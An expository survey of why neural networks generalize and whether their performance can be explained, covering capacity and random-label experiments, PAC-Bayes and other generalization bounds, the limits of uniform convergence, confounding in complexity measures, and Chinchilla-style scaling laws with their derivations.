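# Whether the factors that determine neural network performance can be accurately explained

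## What it means to explain a network's performance

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training program adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples, such as photographs with their correct labels or passages of text with the word that comes next. Neural networks classify images, translate languages and write computer code, and some do it far better than others. Statisticians, physicists and computer scientists have all tried to explain why, but in each field an explanation can fit the evidence well and still name the wrong cause.

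### Networks, training and error

A network consists of units, each of which does a small calculation. A unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. One common choice is the rectifier, or ReLU, written max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Units stand in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The number of layers is the network's depth, and the number of units in a layer is its width. A tiny network with one input x, one ReLU unit and two weights, a and b, computes

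f(x) = b · max(0, a·x).

With a = 1 and b = 1, an input of 1 gives an output of 1. Suppose the right answer is 2. Training needs a number for how wrong the output is, and that number is the loss. Half the squared difference will do here: ½(1 − 2)² = 0.5. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates how the loss would respond to a slight change in each weight (the gradient) and then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols,

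θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)),

where θ stands for all the weights, t counts the steps, ∇L is the gradient of the loss L, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In the example the loss has a slope of −1 for both weights, so a learning rate of 0.1 moves a and b from 1 to 1.1. The output rises to 1.21 and the loss falls to about 0.31. Real training repeats this step a great many times, on networks with as many as hundreds of billions of weights, and usually estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples.

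Performance means how well a network does on data outside its training set. Researchers hold back some data for testing because a network can fit its training examples and still fail on new ones. The usual measure for a classifier is test accuracy, the share of new examples it gets right. A language model may be measured by its loss on new text, which is how badly it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), or by its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions.

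*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) defines a related quantity, the generalization gap, as the error rate over the whole population from which the examples are drawn minus the error rate on the training set. A network that errs on 2% of its training images and 9% of new ones has a gap of 7 percentage points. A network that errs on 40% of both has no gap but is a poor classifier, so explaining the gap explains performance only among networks that fit their training data about equally well. Jiang and colleagues met this condition by training every network until its loss reached the same threshold.

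### What can differ between two networks

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) breaks a training run down into four ingredients: the architecture (how the units connect and what they compute), the data, the task (the loss that training reduces) and the learning rule, which includes the starting weights. Two networks can differ in any of these, as well as in size, usually counted in weights, and compute, the amount of arithmetic used in training.

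Many of the differences are hyperparameters, settings that people choose before training starts. Jiang and colleagues varied seven of them: depth, width, learning rate, batch size, the optimizer (which variant of gradient descent to use), the dropout probability (how often training temporarily switches off a unit) and the weight decay coefficient (how strongly training penalises large weights). Another difference is the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the starting weights. Two runs that differ only in their seed generally end with different weights.

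Scorzato's *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* explains why seeds and starting weights belong on the list. Infinitely many models fit any set of data, however large, and they disagree about unseen cases, so the data alone cannot determine which one a network learns. That also depends on the architecture, the training algorithm and, unless there is evidence otherwise, the details of initialization.

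Other candidate factors form during training instead of being set in advance. These are features, which are patterns in the input that the network's units respond to, and mechanisms that combine those features into an output. They result from the data and the hyperparameters, and are the immediate causes of what the network outputs. "It recognises cars because some of its units detect wheels" and "it recognises cars because its training set had many cars" can both be true, since the many car pictures may have improved recognition by producing the wheel detectors.

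Simon and colleagues stress that researchers can measure every weight, gradient and loss value in a training run. They attribute the difficulty of explaining performance to complexity, because the ingredients interact and the outcome depends on the hyperparameters in subtle ways.

### One prediction or a whole distribution

Much of what is called explanation in machine learning concerns a single output. In *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks*, AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2022) describe a network that labels a photograph "spoonbill" and an explanation method that highlights the bird's head and body. They warn that the highlighted characteristics are not causal factors, because flamingos have the same body shape and colour. Even a perfect highlight would not explain why the network identifies 95% of birds correctly rather than 80%.

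*Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) separates prediction-level from dataset-level interpretation. Interpretations of a few predictions do not always generalize to the whole dataset, because a feature that matters a great deal for one input may matter little for another.

*Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) addresses performance directly. Its method, SAGE, starts from the loss a network would have if it always gave its average prediction, and measures how far the expected loss falls when the network has access to a given subset of the input features. The fall when it has all the features is the network's total predictive power. SAGE divides this total among the features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each feature adds to every possible subset of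 the others.

SAGE scores still describe one fixed network, so they may not show how much a feature matters when a network is retrained without it. Suppose two columns of a dataset carry identical information. A new network trained without one of them does as well as before, so each would look unimportant in an experiment that removes one column at a time and retrains, while SAGE gives them equal credit. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites related counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, which show that the properties that define Shapley values do not guarantee that choosing features by those values gives a good subset to train on.

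An explanation of a network's performance also needs to specify the data on which it is measured. Lipton's essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes a hypothetical dataset in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier that labels everything orange a basketball would be highly accurate on new images from the same source. Its reliance on colour explains both that accuracy and why it would collapse on images from a greengrocer's shop, where other objects are orange.

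### Three standards

Researchers who say that they have explained performance may mean any of three things.

Explaining a network's performance may mean being able to predict it for networks nobody has yet examined. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) take this view in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* and judge theories by their predictions across changes of architecture, data and training settings. They want these predictions to be precise and to depend as little as possible on the details of each case. Testing a network on held-out data gives a very precise estimate of its error, but the estimate has no value as a theory because it is tied to those particular weights and that particular data.

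They may mean that they can say what would happen under an intervention that changed one factor and held the others fixed. This standard has a basis in the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account of causation, which *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarises as treating causal claims as claims about what happens under interventions. By this standard, "more data made it better" means that the same procedure would have produced a worse network with less data.

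Explaining a network's performance may also mean describing its mechanism, the steps by which it turns inputs into outputs, in enough detail that those steps alone would achieve the same performance.

An explanation can meet one of these standards without meeting the others. Simon and colleagues report that, within a family of architectures, the test loss of large networks follows a simple formula based on compute, data and network size. The formula predicts loss without giving a mechanism, since, according to them, nobody yet knows why it has that shape or what determines its exponents.

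Accurate prediction is also not enough to determine the effects of interventions. *Certifying Interventional Agreement* cites a proof by Bareinboim and colleagues that observational data alone leave these effects undetermined in almost all structural causal models, which are systems of equations that state how each quantity depends on its causes. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, illustrate this with a language model that refuses some requests. If the activity in one layer accurately predicts whether the model will refuse, that layer may produce the refusal, but an earlier layer may equally well encode something else that affects both the activity and the refusal. The accuracy of the prediction is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

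Suppose next that researchers overwrite the layer's activity and the refusal rate changes. They have learned the effect of that intervention on the prompts they tried. Joshi and colleagues point out that this doesn't identify *the* refusal mechanism, because other pathways in the model might produce refusals just as well.

Knowing the mechanism behind a network's performance doesn't necessarily let us predict anything about other networks. The complete list of a network's weights specifies exactly how it performs, but it doesn't tell us how a network trained from another seed or on twice the data would perform. A shorter, more readable description helps us predict that only if other networks contain the same mechanism.

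Published work often shifts between these standards. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers on the internal workings of models and judged that about half could be read as claiming more than their evidence supports. The count depends on how they classified verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers may use out of habit, so it measures loose wording and gives little indication of how many of the findings are false.

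### Confounding, and an example with two weights

A confounder is a common cause that makes two things vary together although neither causes the other. Jiang and colleagues describe how one can arise when researchers look for a complexity measure, a number computed from a trained network that is meant to rise with its generalization gap. The same correlation between the measure and the gap can arise in two ways. Changing a hyperparameter might lower the measure, which in turn shrinks the gap, or it might lower the measure and shrink the gap separately, in which case the measure has no effect on the gap.

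The squared weight norm, the sum of the squared weights, is a number of this kind. In the tiny network from before, f(x) = b · max(0, a·x), an input of 3 gives 3 when a = 1 and b = 1. When a = 10 and b = 0.1, the ReLU unit gives 30 and the network's output is again 3. The two versions agree on every input, so they have the same error on any data. But the squared norm is 1² + 1² = 2 for the first version and 10² + 0.1² = 100.01 for the second.

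In a hypothetical experiment with invented numbers, ten ReLU networks trained at a high learning rate finish with a squared norm near 40 and a test error near 8%, while ten trained at a low learning rate finish near 100 and 12%. Norm predicts error very well across the twenty networks, and would keep doing so for new networks trained in the same two ways. Someone then takes a network from the first group, multiplies the weights into some of its units by a constant, and divides the weights out of those units by the same constant, until the squared norm reaches 100. Based on the correlation, the error should now be 12%, but it stays at 8% because the rescaling does not change the network's function. Norm and error were correlated because the learning rate, the confounder in this example, affected both.

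The trick works for ReLU networks in general. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used it against another popular candidate, sharpness, which is how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly. In the tiny network, adding 0.1 to b raises the output from 1 to 1.1 if both weights are 1, but from 1 to 2 if they are 10 and 0.1. Dinh and colleagues proved that rescaling can make a standard measure of sharpness arbitrarily large without changing the network's outputs, and therefore without changing its performance on new data.

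The norm can still be a useful predictor. Dziugaite and colleagues discuss a simpler linear classifier whose error has a provable limit that depends on the norm of the learned weights, even though the error itself does not depend on the norm. They regard the norm in this case as a joint effect of the data and the training rule. It can help predict error as long as nobody changes it directly.

Rescaling a finished network doesn't change its output, but rescaling the starting weights can ruin the training that follows. If both versions of the tiny network take the training step from before, with input 1, target 2 and learning rate 0.1, the version with weights of 1 and 1 moves to an output of 1.21. In the version with weights of 10 and 0.1, the slope for b is ten times steeper, so b jumps from 0.1 to 1.1 while a barely moves. The output rises to about 11, and the loss rises from 0.5 to about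 41.

Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015), in *Path-SGD*, found the same effect in full-size networks. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 4,000 units on four image datasets, once from ordinary starting weights and once after rescaling randomly chosen units, which left the starting function unchanged. Ordinary gradient descent did much worse from the rescaled start, and in many cases its error was too high to fit on their graphs. A modified method designed to ignore such rescaling produced identical curves from both starts, which indicates that the gap came from how gradient descent responds to the scale of the weights. Whether weight norm affects error therefore depends on how the norm is changed and at what point in training.

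Theorems, scaling formulas and statistical comparisons of released models bear mainly on prediction. The comparisons are observational, because nobody randomly assigned the differences between the models. Retraining a network with one factor changed bears on intervention, as does ablation, which disables part of a trained network. Reverse-engineering bears on mechanism. Input attribution scores the parts of an input by their importance to the output, and tests of it check whether it finds the cues a network actually uses. Every kind of evidence faces the problem of identifiability, which is whether the evidence singles out one explanation or fits several equally well.

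## Mathematical bounds on error on new data

A generalization bound is a theorem that puts an upper limit on a network's error on new data without using a test set. Most bounds have the form

error on new data ≤ training error + penalty,

and hold with high probability over the random choice of training examples. They assume that the training examples and the new ones are independent draws from the same source, so they would not cover the basketball classifier once it reached the greengrocer's shop.

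A held-out test set measures error more precisely than a bound does, but theorists wanted bounds because the penalty in a bound depends on some property of the network or its training, such as the number of weights. If networks with that property provably have a small generalization gap, the property looks like the reason the gap is small. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes the classical explanation of this type, that a learning method generalizes well because it chooses from a simple class of models or gives up some fit to the training data in exchange for simplicity.

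### Capacity and random labels

If someone chooses a classifier before seeing any data, its error on 50,000 random examples will almost certainly be within one percentage point of its error on the whole population, for the same reason that opinion polls work. This reasoning doesn't apply to a trained classifier, because training uses the examples to choose it. With enough classifiers to choose from, one will fit the examples by luck.

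The classical remedy is uniform convergence. For nearly all training sets, it guarantees that every classifier in the class has a training error close to its true error, so the guarantee covers whichever classifier training picks. Vapnik and Chervonenkis showed in 1971 that a class of two-way classifiers has this guarantee exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension measures the capacity of the class as the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can split three points (not in a row) in all eight ways but can't do this for any four points, so their VC dimension is 3. The smaller the VC dimension compared with the number of examples, the tighter the bound on the gap between training error and true error.

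The VC dimension of a neural network is usually at least its number of weights, so the bound can be informative only when there are at least as many examples as weights. Many successful networks have far more weights than examples. One could still hope that training reaches only a small, simple subset of the functions the network can represent.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this hope on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They trained several networks with the same settings on the true labels and on random labels. With the true labels, all four networks below classified every training image correctly. The percentages are shares of images classified correctly by networks trained without data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) or weight decay.

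| Network | Weights | True labels, new images | Random labels, training images | Random labels, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1.65 million | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1.39 million | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 1.21 million | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

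Inception's gap between training and test accuracy was about 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. A penalty that depends only on the class of functions Inception can represent is the same in both cases. It has to be large enough to cover the 90-point gap, so it is useless for the network trained on true labels. The part of the class that training can reach must also be large, because a network confined to a small class could not have fitted the random labels.

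Capacity also does not explain why one architecture performs better than another. The fully connected network with three hidden layers has slightly more weights than Inception and also fits random labels perfectly, but when trained on true labels it classifies only 52% of new images correctly, compared with 86% for Inception.

Because the experiment changed only the labels, it shows that the networks' success depends on a real relation between images and labels. It doesn't identify what in the network or its training uses that relation. Explicit regularization, meaning deliberate measures against overfitting, accounts for little of that success. Adding both data augmentation and weight decay raised Inception's accuracy on new images only from 85.75% to 89.05%.

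None of this contradicts the classical theorem. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that finite capacity is necessary for a guarantee that covers every possible data distribution, but a method without that guarantee can still do well on particular data.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") replace the size of the class with a measure of how far learning has moved from an initial guess. Before seeing the training data, the analyst chooses a probability distribution P over all possible settings of the weights, the prior. After training, the analyst chooses a second distribution Q, usually concentrated around the trained weights. In a common version of the theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ,

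expected error ≤ training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n).

Both errors are averages over networks drawn at random from Q. Here n is the number of training examples, and δ is the accepted probability that an unusual training set makes the bound fail. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(q(w)/p(w)) over weights w drawn from Q, where q and p are the densities of Q and P. It is zero when Q equals P and grows as Q concentrates on weights that were improbable under P. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that learning may adapt to the data, but that more adaptation raises the bound through this term.

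For n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 9, which has little effect on the bound. If KL = 5,000, the added error is √(5,009/100,000), or about 0.22, so a network with 2% training error has an expected error of at most about 24%. If KL = 1,000,000, the added error is about 3.2. Error rates cannot exceed 1, so this bound is vacuous, meaning that it rules nothing out.

KL can also be understood as a file size. If Q consists of a single network, KL is ln(1/P), where P is now the prior probability of that network. Under a prior that favours short descriptions, this is roughly 0.69 times the length of the network's description in bits, so a KL of 5,000 corresponds to about 900 bytes. Storing Inception's 1.65 million weights as 32-bit numbers takes about 6.6 million bytes, which is hundreds of times too many for a non-vacuous bound from 50,000 examples. The analyst therefore has to find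 a much shorter description of a network that works about as well.

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, did this by adding noise to the weights. They trained networks on 55,000 images of handwritten digits to tell 0–4 from 5–9. They replaced each trained weight with a bell curve, from which the network draws a new value every time it makes a prediction. A weight that tolerates a lot of noise needs little precision and so adds little to KL. They centred the prior on the random starting weights, which don't depend on the data. They then adjusted the centres and widths of the bell curves to make the bound as low as possible.

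For a network with one hidden layer of 600 units and 471,000 weights, KL was 5,144 and the bound was 16.1%. (The formula above would give about 24%; Dziugaite and Roy used a tighter version.) The noisy network's error on test images was 3.4%, and the original network's was 1.8%. When Dziugaite and Roy repeated the procedure with random labels, KL rose to 201,131 and the bound became vacuous. The upper limit they calculated for the VC dimension was 26 million in both cases.

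This bound applies to the noisy network, not the one that gradient descent produced. It explains more than the VC bound because it separates real labels from random ones and links the difference to how much noise the weights can tolerate. Dziugaite and Roy acknowledge that it doesn't explain the actual error rate. It also doesn't explain the differences between networks. Their largest network, with 2.4 million weights, had a bound of 22.3%, well above 16.1%, but its noisy version made almost the same share of errors on test images, 3.5%.

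### Bounds for large models

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) obtained non-vacuous bounds for language models with up to 70 billion weights. Earlier work had counted each training document as one example. With so few examples, the bounds were non-vacuous only for versions of GPT-2 compressed so heavily that they wrote ungrammatical text. Lotfi and colleagues counted each token instead. Tokens in a document depend on the ones before them, so the team could not make the usual assumption that examples are independent. They instead used a theorem about martingales, random sequences whose expected next change, given everything so far, is zero.

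They used versions of Meta's LLaMA models with every weight rounded to 2, 3 or 4 bits, and measured complexity by file size. At 2 bits per weight, the 70-billion-weight model takes up about 140 billion bits. The dataset has 1.2 trillion tokens, so the square root in the bound is about 0.2, and the formula multiplies this by the range of possible losses.

The bound applies to the rounded model and limits its average loss only on new next tokens drawn after contexts in the training set, not on new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this loss is still informative because most contexts allow many continuations. They estimated it for GPT-2 models of several sizes and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. This is weak support, since almost anything that improves with model size would correlate with accuracy in such a comparison. Compressing the models further gave a better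 clue to why they generalize. They lost memorised facts faster than they lost the ability to continue structured patterns, which fits the idea that the compressible part of what a model learns is the part that carries over to new data.

Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, aimed to bound the error of the trained network itself. Their method divides the space of images into 200 regions and computes a penalty from the number of training images in each. They applied it to thirty published classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. For one large vision transformer, with 3.5% training error and 20.3% test error, the upper limit on error on new data was 40.1%, or 30.0% when they used held-out images to choose the regions.

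The penalty doesn't depend on the network. With randomly chosen regions, it is 36.65 percentage points for all thirty classifiers, so the bound ranks them by training error alone. The vision transformer's bound is lower than the 42.2% bound for RegNet Y 128GF, whose test error is only 11.8%. Than and Phan offer the computed bound as a certificate, not as a way to understand generalization.

The theorem also conflicts with an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which a network trained on ImageNet with random labels reached 95.2% accuracy on the training images. Than and Phan state the theorem for any network, including one that depends on the training data, and put no condition on the labels, so it should apply to this network. The images are the same, so the penalty is still 36.65 points, which would limit the error on new examples to about 41%. But no network can predict random labels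 better than chance, so the true error is 99.9%. The theorem therefore can't be correct as stated, and the figures of 30% and 40% are not guarantees.

They also report a correlation of 0.986 across six networks between test error and a quantity they call Align. Align is a weighted sum of a network's errors in the different regions, measured on ImageNet's validation images. A high correlation is expected because both quantities measure error on held-out images.

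### Where uniform convergence fails

After the random-label experiment, many theorists tried to rescue uniform convergence by applying it only to the networks that training tends to produce, such as those whose weights stay near their starting values. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) first tested how such bounds change with more data, using five-layer networks trained on handwritten digits, one image at a time. The test error fell in proportion to m^(−0.43), where m is the number of training examples, while two prominent bounds rose at least as fast as m^0.68. At those rates, sixteen times as much data cuts the error by about 70% and makes the bounds more than six times as large. The bounds scaled better with larger batches.

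They then proved that the problem can lie in uniform convergence itself. Their simplest example is a linear classifier. Each input has a few signal coordinates, which reveal the label y (+1 or −1), and a huge number of noise coordinates drawn from a bell curve. The classifier starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step on the training set. Its signal weights then point in the right direction, and its noise weights are the sum of the noise in all the training inputs, each multiplied by its label.

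With the scales that Nagarajan and Kolter chose, the signal adds 4y to the output for every input. On a new input, the noise adds almost nothing because it is unrelated to the noise in the training set, so the classifier gets the label right. On a training input, the noise adds about 32y because the weights contain a copy of that input's noise. Reversing the sign of the noise in every training input, while keeping the signal and labels the same, changes the noise's contribution to about −32y. The output is then about −28y, so the classifier gets every one of these examples wrong.

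The reversed dataset is exactly as probable as the original, because a bell curve is symmetric. Uniform convergence requires a single penalty large enough for every classifier in the class on nearly every dataset that could have come up. The penalty has to account for reversed datasets too, since each is also an ordinary training set. It has to cover a classifier whose true error is below some tiny ε but whose error on a reversed dataset is 100%, so it must be at least 1 − ε. This holds even if the class contains only classifiers that this training method produces, all with true error below ε.

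Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behavior in a ReLU network. They trained it to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1, and it did well on new points. When they moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all the moved points.

The proof applies to bounds that limit the difference between training error and true error in both directions, as existing techniques do. It doesn't cover training with explicit regularization such as weight decay. Nagarajan and Kolter show that PAC-Bayes bounds also become nearly vacuous in their examples. Setting the noise weights to zero would give a classifier with low error and a good bound, but that bound would not fully explain why the original classifier works. They suspect that bounds on noisy or compressed networks succeed for the same reason, because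 the modification removes the part of the network that prevents a good bound.

### No bound is tight everywhere

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proved that in the overparameterized setting, no bound that depends only on the training set and the learned network can be uniformly tight, meaning close to the true error for every combination of training algorithm and data distribution. Overparameterized here means that the network can represent too rich a class of functions for any algorithm to learn every one of them from the available examples.

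The core of the argument fits into an example with 100,000 images that a class of networks can label in every possible way, so its VC dimension is at least 100,000. The training set shows the labels of 50,000 of them. Consider two situations in which training returns the same network:

- The algorithm has a built-in preference for this network, and the network happens to be right about every image. Its true error is 0.
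- The algorithm picks at random among all networks that fit the training set, and the true labels of the other 50,000 images are random too. The network is wrong on about half of those, so its true error is about 25%.

The training set and the network are identical in both situations, so any formula that uses only these gives the same number for both, and that number must be off by at least 12.5 percentage points in one of them. For VC dimension d and n examples with n ≤ d/2, the unavoidable inaccuracy is about (d − n)/4d, which is at least 1/8. Gastpar and colleagues show that a formula that does well on the first kind of situation fails on roughly half of all combinations of the second kind, so the problem isn't limited to a few contrived cases.

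A bound may also use full knowledge of the training algorithm. Gastpar and colleagues prove that even then, if an algorithm learns certain families of tasks well, no bound for it can be tight on all distributions. The algorithm succeeds by favouring some answers, and a small training set can look the same whether the favoured answer is right or wrong. In one of their examples, with 11 possible labels, no formula can get within 0.45 of the true error more than about 60% of the time.

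These theorems don't apply to a held-out test set, because it provides new labels. They also don't imply that a given bound is loose for a given network and dataset.

### Realistic data

Most of the tasks in these proofs have arbitrary labels, and people train networks on such tasks only to demonstrate something. Gastpar and colleagues accept that one could therefore dismiss uniform tightness as unimportant. They recommend that theorists state the distributions or algorithms for which a bound is meant to be tight.

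Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that older theory already handles realistic cases. PAC-Bayes bounds depend on which solutions are likely, so a huge range of possible solutions doesn't weaken the guarantee if training favours simple ones among those that fit. Wilson illustrates this with a 15th-order polynomial that is penalised more heavily for using higher powers of x. Given points on a straight line, it produces the line, although it could fit them with infinitely many other curves. On three test problems, it matched or beat both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial at every sample size. Wilson also reproduced the random-label results with a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical method that isn't a neural network. For large networks, Wilson claims that training finds solutions that fit the data and compress well, and that the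 bounds use these two properties to guarantee a limit on error on new data.

Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that the guarantee relies on an assumption about the data. The theorem holds for any prior, but the bound is small only if networks that fit the data have short descriptions under the chosen prior. Real datasets seem to allow this and random labels don't, but the theorem doesn't explain why. How simple a network is also depends on the language used to describe it. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, computed bounds for language model prompts. One hand-written prompt for detecting hate speech had a KL divergence of 39.6 under a general prior and 26.9 under a prior that mentioned hate speech, although its test error was 14.5% in both cases.

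Wilson's account is the best explanation that bounds have produced, but it is incomplete. It explains that a network performs well because it is compressible and fits the data, but not why training finds such a network. Explaining that requires evidence about training and data that no bound contains. The account also can't explain why one network outperforms another, because a bound is only an upper limit. A network with a limit of 22% may well make fewer errors than one with a limit of 16%. The blog post *Do we know why deep learning generalizes yet?* observes that a bound is a mathematical truth, so experiments can't refute it unless someone adds the hypothesis that networks with lower bounds do better. It adds that most bounds do badly when researchers test this hypothesis.

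## Theories that predict loss from model size and data

A generalization bound puts a ceiling on a network's error. A scaling law predicts the loss itself, often for networks larger than any in the data behind the law. The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion weights, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens, and fitted one formula to the final losses:

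L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. It isn't zero, because nobody can be certain how a text will continue. A/N^α is the extra loss from having too few weights, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having too little text. The exponents α and β determine how fast these two terms shrink. If β is 0.285, twice as much text cuts the data term by 18%.

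### A worked prediction

Hoffmann and colleagues also trained a larger model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 20 tokens per weight, or 1.4 trillion tokens. With their coefficients the formula gives

1.693 + 406.4/(70 billion)^0.339 + 410.7/(1.4 trillion)^0.285 ≈ 1.693 + 0.085 + 0.142 = 1.92.

The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A loss of 1.92 corresponds to a typical probability of about 15%.

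*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours in a published graph, fitted the same formula to them and got different coefficients.

| | Original fit | Re-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Chinchilla: loss from limited size | 0.085 | 0.081 |
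| Chinchilla: loss from limited data | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Chinchilla: predicted loss | 1.92 | 1.97 |

The two predictions differ by less than 3%, but the loss from limited data is almost twice as high in the original fit. The difference affects the best use of a compute budget. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a fixed budget allows either a larger network or more text. At Chinchilla's scale, the original coefficients imply that about 70 tokens per weight is best. The new ones imply about 20, which agrees with two other methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used. The fitting program in the original work had stopped too early, as one of its lead authors later confirmed. The new coefficients are also uncertain. B, for example, has a standard error of 1,293.

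In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) altered the original Chinchilla analysis in several ways and concluded that its advice on dividing compute between model size and data is robust.

### What a fitted curve leaves open

*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes Hoffmann and colleagues' full dataset well. But when the formula is fitted only to the lower-compute training runs, its predictions for the higher-compute runs get worse as the gap in compute grows.

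One reason is that very different coefficients can fit the same runs about equally well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and searched for coefficients that fit at least as well as those from the standard procedure. They extended the resulting curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. Depending on the dataset, the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Some of this spread comes from poor optimization, since the standard fits were between 2% and 180% worse than the best possible ones. But better optimization doesn't always remove the spread. On an artificial dataset, two curves within 1% of the best fit still differed by a factor of 75.

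This identifiability problem affects the exponents as well as the forecasts. If exponents of 0.28 and 0.37 fit a dataset almost as well as 0.33 does, the dataset gives little support to a theory that predicts 0.33.

Hoffmann and colleagues chose N and D themselves, so their runs are interventions, and the formula describes what happens when someone trains the same kind of network on more text, which a correlation alone would not show. However, other settings have to change along with N and D, so the exponents partly reflect how the networks were trained. An earlier scaling law by Kaplan and colleagues (2020) recommended a different balance between size and data. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Porian and colleagues traced the disagreement to the compute used by the last layer, the length of the warm-up at the start of training, and whether the optimizer's settings were tuned separately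 for each size.

The fit doesn't explain why β is near 0.37 rather than 0.2, or what would change it, because the exponents are estimated from the same losses they summarise. An explanation has to derive them from something else.

### Three sources of a power law

One derivation starts from the geometry of the data. A photograph of a face has thousands of pixels, but faces vary in far fewer independent ways, such as pose and lighting. If examples vary in d independent ways, halving the distance between neighbouring examples takes 2^d times as many examples. A network that fills the gaps between its training examples makes smaller errors when the gaps are smaller, so its loss falls as D^(−c/d), where D is the number of training examples and c depends on how smoothly the right answer changes with the input. Loss should therefore fall more slowly with D when the data vary in more ways.

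*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud et al., 2023) instead treats a model's ability as a collection of separate skills, some needed much more often than others. It assumes that the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−z), and that the network learns common skills first. A network with room for n skills still fails when it needs a rarer one. If z is greater than 1, the total frequency of the rarer skills is proportional to n^(−(z−1)), so if n grows in proportion to the number of parameters N, the loss falls as N^(−(z−1)).

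Limited data leads to a different exponent. A network learns a skill only if it appears in the training data some minimum number of times, and D tokens contain the k-th skill about D·k^(−z) times. The network therefore learns roughly D^(1/z) skills, and the loss falls as D^(−(1−1/z)). With z = 1.5, the exponents are 0.5 for model size and 0.33 for data.

Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) solved a similar case exactly in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*. Their model predicts the next word from the current word alone and represents each word by a fixed list of random numbers, whose length is the model's width. When the frequency of the k-th most common word falls as k^(−z) with z above 1, the part of the loss due to limited width falls as width^(−(z−1)), the same exponent as for skills. In real text, however, they measured z = 0.935 and z = 0.944. For z below 1 and a very large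 vocabulary, the loss does not follow such a power law, and extra width barely helps until the width is comparable to the vocabulary size. At exactly z = 1, the loss falls with the logarithm of the width, so with a vocabulary of 40,000 words, a width of 200 would remove about half of the avoidable loss.

Enoch and Dohmatob report that losses on both text collections closely match their curves. Word frequencies therefore seem too evenly spread to produce a power law in this way. The frequencies of skills may fall more steeply, but measuring how often a model needs a skill is much harder than counting words.

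*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) derives a scaling exponent that hardly depends on how often each feature occurs. A network of width m represents features as directions in an m-dimensional space. At most m directions can be mutually perpendicular, but language models represent many more features than that, which is called superposition. The directions therefore overlap, and features interfere with each other. The squared overlap of two random directions averages 1/m, so the error from interference, and with it the loss, falls as 1/m.

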